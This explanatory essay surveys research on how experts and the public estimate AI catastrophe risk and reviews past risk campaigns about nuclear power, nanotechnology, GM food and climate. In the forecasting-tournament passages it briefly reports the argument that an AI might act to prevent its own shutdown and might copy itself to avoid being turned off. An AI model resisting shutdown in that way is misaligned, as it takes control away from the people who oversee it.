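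Surveys of larger groups can look just as alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer in several rounds, usually after seeing a summary of each other's answers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. However, the study's definition of a "catastrophe" was broad enough that it could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy.

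The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting, used a much stricter definition when it questioned its regular panel in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of all people, or over 800 million, within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

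| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A journalist could honestly report that experts put the chance of "AI catastrophe" by 2030 above 10 percent or below 0.1 percent, depending on the study and scenario.

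### Who is more worried?

The public worries more than experts about some harms but not others. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academics with knowledge of AI about 71 possible developments over the next ten years. Each person rated 15 of them. Members of the public thought it more likely than the academics did that "AI will destroy humanity" and that humans will lose control of AI. Across all the statements, they also saw more risk and less benefit.

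The academics were not a random sample, since the researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts, and about two-thirds were from Germany. People answered on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", so nobody can convert the gap into a difference in probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite pattern for a smaller disaster. It asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent and the median member of the public said 35 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave the highest figure, 70 percent. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

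A campaign to bring public opinion into line with expert opinion might therefore have to make people less afraid of extinction and more afraid of power cuts. It would also have to make them more hopeful about AI's overall effect. In a survey by the same institute a month earlier, 57.5 percent of experts but only 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

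### The missing answer key

Asking anyone for a single probability may be a mistake. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, counting only the side they are sure of, or at 4/6, counting every side that could have one. Giving both numbers shows how much they don't know.

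Most surveys allow only one number, and the format of the question can change it drastically. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who didn't, roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million. A campaigner who asked for percentages before a course and odds after it could therefore record a large drop in perceived risk even if the course taught nothing.

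Chatbots may give people a false impression that experts agree. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. A pupil who checks a doom narrative by asking three chatbots might conclude that experts have settled on 10 percent.

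People can hold accurate beliefs about how AI researchers disagree. For example, a teacher can test whether pupils know that some put the risk at zero and others put it above 50 percent.

### The persuasion tournament

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's best arguments, a long discussion should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this between June and October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons over four stages. They could win money for persuading others as well as for forecasting well.

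Rewarding accuracy about the year 2100 is difficult because forecasters would have to wait until then to be paid. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 1 percent, can report both numbers, and her score depends on the second.

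Forecasters with high scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk, but this may not mean that the sceptics were better judges. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

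*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The organisers counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

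Sceptics on the teams said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Worried participants replied that an AI might act first to stop people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because they faced little risk of embarrassment over forecasts for the distant future. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

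Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* offered more mundane explanations. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another said he had never changed his mind in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up a call. According to another comment, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

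The two groups also came from different social circles. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI, so the difference in social circles may partly explain the gap in the forecasts, and experts from elsewhere might have been less worried.

The two sides still largely agreed about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. A campaign could therefore cut people's estimates of extinction risk to an eighth of their previous level and leave their support for safety research unchanged.

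### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

The tournament covered many subjects, so participants may not have spent enough time on AI. In April and May 2023, the institute held a longer discussion of AI alone. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking, sometimes on video calls, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

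From start to end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent.

The sceptics' arguments were not the main reason for the fall from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The public alarm of spring 2023 made some of the most worried people less worried, because they now thought somebody might act.

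Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem either. They also agreed about much of the future. Both thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

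Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Economists and forecasters seem to divide in a similar way over AI and growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive.

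The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a reassuring development by 2030 that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should rise to 29.7 percent, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

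One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. Even so, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

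The project was small, and agreement was unlikely because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. They found the concerned participants through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. People with milder views might have changed their views more. The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Price makes a similar argument in defence of the warnings.

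### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants had badly underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
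| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This result supports the worried experts less than it appears to, because both groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. People who forecast the short run well were also no more or less worried about the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a benchmark on which a different group of forecasters erred in the other direction, expecting more progress than there was.

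Events may do more than arguments to bring the two sides together. The institute asked its newer panel in 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The average expert's answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. However, the question was about impact, and people who agree that AI will be important may still disagree about whether it will be deadly.

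If no catastrophe happens by 2100, that will be only weak evidence that the sceptics' forecast was better. That outcome is about 1.25 times as likely under their final estimate of a 0.12 percent risk as under the concerned group's estimate of 20 percent (0.9988 / 0.8). If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

### Ordinary citizens

Superforecasters and AI experts are unusual, so their stubbornness may not be typical. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups, question experts and then fill in the questionnaire again. Ideally, a control group answers both times without taking part. In a citizens' assembly, a smaller group usually meets for longer and agrees on recommendations, which may reveal little about how each member's beliefs changed.

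Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative forum in 2023 with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how AI chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be. Any change in their opinions on those questions would be poor evidence of how deliberation affects fear of extinction caused by AI.

Writing the briefing would be the hardest part of a deliberative poll on existential risk. If the booklet gave the AI researchers' median of 5 percent, participants might move their estimates towards it, as some people in AI Impacts' poll may have done. If it gave the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, their estimates might be lower. The organisers could give randomly chosen groups different booklets, each accurate, and see whether the groups' estimates still differed after a weekend of discussion. If they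 did, the choice of figure would have mattered more than the deliberation.

### What follows for newcomers

The two projects do not rule out that short campaigns can change people's minds, because many participants had held their views for years and some had built careers on them. Most people have no such commitment, and at Harvard the listeners who knew least about the arguments changed their views the most.

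A large change in a newcomer's estimate is poor evidence of learning. In Georgiadis's surveys, a single article or video raised the average estimate by 6.8 percentage points, more than either group's median moved in eight weeks of argument. One article or video is unlikely to have contained better reasons than the 22 participants found in that time. More probably, the respondents had never thought about the number before and did not hold their estimates firmly, so a reassuring video might have lowered them just as easily.

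The projects also count against the hope that the fear would disappear if people understood AI better. The concerned participants and the sceptics understood each other's arguments, but neither group was persuaded. Two pupils could get full marks for explaining both sides in an excellent course on AI risk and still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of a hundred.

A short campaign may work mainly by suggesting a starting point. After a lesson on past technology panics, people may start from the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly and most alarms are false, while after a talk about what humans did to less intelligent species, they may start from the concerned group's view. Either could change a newcomer's estimate a lot without adding any evidence about AI.

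## Campaigns about nuclear, genetic and climate risks

Earlier attempts to reduce or increase public fear of new technologies had mixed results. Lessons on genetics made students less worried about genetically modified food, but reading two balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology slightly widened the disagreement between Americans with different values. Frightening messages make people somewhat more likely to follow health advice, but there is much less evidence that they work for shared dangers such as nuclear war or climate change.

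### Why death counts did not reassure people

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, food colouring and nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each item caused in a year, while the other groups' ratings followed it much less closely.

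When Slovic's team asked how many people nuclear power would kill in an average year, the League members and students gave a lower figure than for anything else on the list, so they had not simply overestimated the usual death toll. But many of them expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year.

Slovic found that two qualities explained much of the difference between lay and expert ratings of risk. The more important was dread, which people feel towards dangers that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on them. The other was unfamiliarity, meaning that a danger is new, hard to observe and poorly understood.

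Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, while another kills nobody for 99 years and then 10,000 people in a single accident. Both are equally risky when measured by expected deaths per year, but most people would find the second more frightening. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because an accident that empties a city does harm that a death count leaves out.

This helps explain why statistics did so little to reassure people about nuclear power. Its defenders often said that living near a reactor for a year was as risky as driving an extra three miles. The comparison covered ordinary years, which people already thought were safe. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant killed nobody at the time, but it badly damaged the industry because people took it as a sign that the experts were not in control.

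A superintelligence that escapes human control has nearly all the qualities that produce dread, so a fact sheet on how few people AI has killed would probably do little to reassure people. People may get used to chatbots through daily use and still find superintelligence just as strange. AI experts also have no agreed risk figure to explain, whereas nuclear engineers broadly agreed on theirs.

### Two paragraphs on nanotechnology

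Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers watch opinions form. In polls from the 2000s, few Americans had heard of it, but those who had were mostly in favour. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as knowledge spread. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues (2008) tested this against the rival prediction that people would interpret the same information to fit their values. The journal version appeared as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

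The researchers surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher scores being more favourable.

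The study had used earlier questions to group people by their values. Hierarchical individualists respect established authority and want markets left alone, while egalitarian communitarians dislike inequality and put collective interests first.

| Average score | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
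| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

The information had no effect on average because people moved in opposite directions. Liberals started out more favourable than conservatives and ended up less favourable.

Kahan and colleagues overstate this result when they say it "strongly confirmed" their prediction. Each of the two value groups moved by 0.16 points, about 5 percent of the scale's range, and they ended up only 0.24 points apart. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Even then, the split between hierarchical and egalitarian people in general met only a lenient 10 percent threshold.

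Their evidence against the original argument is more convincing. Among people who had read only the definition, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. (One sentence in the paper reverses the first figure, but the paper's table is consistent with the rest of the argument.) The familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that, so people who read about new technology are probably less worried about many things to begin with. Researchers could run the same check on AI literacy by asking whether people who score well on AI tests are also less afraid of unrelated dangers.

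*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments. In one, people read arguments from fictional experts and tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values. People with different values disagreed less when each side of the debate included experts with values like their own. In the other, researchers emphasised that nanotechnology could protect people from alarming threats, such as arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons. Readers then thought nanotechnology itself was riskier, apparently because their anxiety about the threats carried over to the technology. An advertisement that presents AI as a defence against a serious danger might likewise make AI seem riskier.

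Balanced information might well divide people over AI, as it did over nanotechnology. Experts have not settled the risks of AI, just as they had not settled those of nanotechnology, and liberals and conservatives have already moved apart on AI. But most of the Americans who read about nanotechnology in 2006 knew almost nothing about it beforehand. People who have used chatbots for years and heard the warnings about AI would probably change their views less after reading two paragraphs.

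### Lessons on genetic modification

*Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues, 2019) reports more encouraging evidence for teaching. In its first three studies, which were surveys, people who knew more about genetic modification tended to view modified food more favourably. A liking for natural food predicted attitudes much better than knowledge did.

The fourth study was an experiment with 231 American students. For three weeks, a randomly chosen half learned online about genes, DNA and the methods of genetic modification, while the others learned about nutrition and metabolism. The final analysis covered 160 students and compared their answers from the week before the lessons with their answers from the week after.

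| Average score | Genetics: before | Genetics: after | Nutrition: before | Nutrition: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to modified food | 4.60 | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Seeing modified food as risky | 3.67 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Correct answers out of 14 | 4.77 | 6.32 | 4.48 | 5.20 |

After the lessons, the genetics group saw modified food as 0.35 standard deviations less risky than the nutrition group did. On average, the genetics group still answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

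Some of the change may be a demand effect, since the students answered the same questions about modified food before and after three weeks of lessons on it, which they took for course credit. A word-sorting test meant to detect whether people automatically associate modified food with pleasant things showed no change. Such tests are unreliable, though, so the students' stated opinions may still have been sincere. No follow-up months later tested whether those opinions lasted.

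### Why the two experiments differed

McPhetres and colleagues think their lessons worked because they were neutral. In earlier experiments, other researchers had told people that modified food was low in risk or listed its benefits, and opinions became more polarised. But neutrality can't explain the contrast with nanotechnology, because Kahan's paragraphs were also neutral. The genetics lessons may not have been fully neutral, because the researchers chose material that would help students answer a quiz covering the benefits of modified food as well as the science.

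The kind of information seems to matter more. Kahan's readers saw lists of possible benefits and harms but had no way to weigh them, which probably explains why they fell back on their values. The students learned how something works, which can correct specific mistakes. For example, someone who fears that eating a modified tomato will alter her genes has less to fear once she knows what happens to DNA in food.

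The students also had an expert conclusion to move towards. In 2016, the US National Academy of Sciences reported no convincing evidence that genetically modified food harms health or the environment. A similar lesson can raise concern where experts agree that a danger is real. In research by the psychologist Michael Ranney, short explanations of how greenhouse gases trap heat made people more likely to accept that global warming is happening. In both cases, teaching the mechanism moved people towards the scientists' view, making them less worried about food and more worried about the climate.

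The two results may not conflict, because genetics lessons could have shifted the average and also widened a political gap. McPhetres and colleagues checked whether the lessons worked differently for students who were religious or preferred natural food, and found no sign that they did. They did not report the same check for political views, and a sample of 160 would reveal only large differences anyway.

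A lesson on how AI works would correct some mistakes, but it could also worry people, because engineers can't fully explain how a language model reaches its answers. Experts have no agreed conclusion about superintelligence that learners could move towards. Attitudes to genetically modified food were not closely tied to American party politics, but attitudes to AI increasingly are. Chatbot users would also compare the lesson with their own experience, whereas people rarely notice that they are eating modified food.

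### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched it. No documentary about AI has reached nearly as many people in one evening.

Many people expected the television film *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast on the same evening. They describe their results as "unexpected" in the subtitle, and the general impression from polls at the time was that the film had changed few minds. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), based on a telephone survey of parents the following night, found that the film was not very upsetting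 overall.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, disputed the impression left by the polls. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. They asked, among other things, about the salience of nuclear war and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it. A film could affect either without changing anyone's view on how many missiles the country needs, so a poll about arms policy could miss its main effect.

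The film was famous before it was shown, so people in all of these studies had already read about it when they answered the "before" questions. The surveys may therefore have missed part of its effect, but the wider trend gives little reason to think the effect was large. In a master's thesis on the period, Powell reports that Americans' sense that nuclear war was near peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared.

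One reason may be that the film showed how terrible a nuclear war would be, which most viewers already believed, but offered little evidence about how likely one was. Its most important viewer may have been Ronald Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film helped reverse the president's rhetoric and policy. But several other frightening events happened that autumn, including a NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviet Union, and nobody can separate their influence from the film's.

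Viewers of *The Day After* in 1983 already knew that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy cities, while many viewers today, and some experts, doubt that superintelligence is possible. A film that made the danger from AI seem real could therefore change more minds than *The Day After* did. But viewers' experience with helpful chatbots might make the danger harder to believe.

### *An Inconvenient Truth*

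In the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, the former US vice president Al Gore tried to explain both the evidence for climate change and its danger. The psychologist Jessica Nolan (2010), in *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, found that viewers knew more, were more concerned and were more willing to act after watching it. But a month later, she found no sign that they had changed their behaviour.

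In *The Al Gore Effect*, Grant Jacobsen (2011) studied purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, purchases rose by about 50 percent in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because people were spending their own money and didn't know anyone was studying them. But so few people bought offsets that even a 50 percent rise involved only a tiny part of the public. There was little evidence that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

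Climate scientists largely agreed about the cause of warming, so viewers who became more concerned after watching Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* were moving towards the expert view. Experts disagree about AI risk, so a film about it could not move viewers towards a shared expert view. Gore was also one of the best-known Democrats in the United States, which probably made his message easier for Republicans to dismiss. Campaigns about AI risk could face the same problem if one party adopts their cause.

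### Fear with a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. In a study of 63 students, Steyaert (1985) predicted that *The Day After* would make viewers less inclined to work against nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. A study that small could detect only a large effect. Researchers have since run enough experiments on other topics to test the general idea.

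*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. In each sample, some people saw a fear appeal and others saw a milder message or none. The outcome was how closely people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched the message's advice.

| Type of fear appeal | Samples | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
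| All | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Tells people that they can act or that acting works | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Does not tell them this | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends doing something once | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |

An effect of 0.29 means the average person who saw a fear appeal followed its advice more closely than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. The researchers also tested predictions from terror management theory, which some campaigners use to explain why people resist messages about extinction. Mentioning death did not change the effects in the ways the theory predicts.

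*Threatening communication*, a stricter review, reaches a different conclusion about messages without a remedy. It included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and then measured behaviour. In these, a threat worked only when people felt able to do something about it. Only six studies met those conditions, so the result is much less certain than it sounds. Still, both reviews suggest that a warning should tell people what they can do.

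*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) found that fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of doing it had no detectable added effect. In 19 comparisons within experiments, messages with either kind of reassurance were more effective than messages without it by 0.79 standard deviations. The true benefit is probably smaller, because some of the comparison messages told people that the action was difficult or useless.

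These results are hard to apply to AI. About four-fifths of the samples in the 2015 review concerned health, where experts usually agree on the danger, neither political party objects to the advice, and a person can protect herself by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. A person cannot protect herself from a superintelligence, even by avoiding chatbots. In the later review, messages about the environment, perhaps the closest parallel to AI, had an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations across 11 comparisons. Messages about dental hygiene, which a person can control, did almost as badly, at 0.10, so the weak result for the environment may not be due to how little one person can do about pollution.

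AI campaigners could still tell people that writing to a politician works, but it is uncertain whether it does, so a campaign that promised success might persuade people by misleading them. A believable remedy could also make the danger seem smaller, as political attention did for some worried forecasters in 2023. A campaign that offered one might therefore collect more signatures but leave people less afraid.
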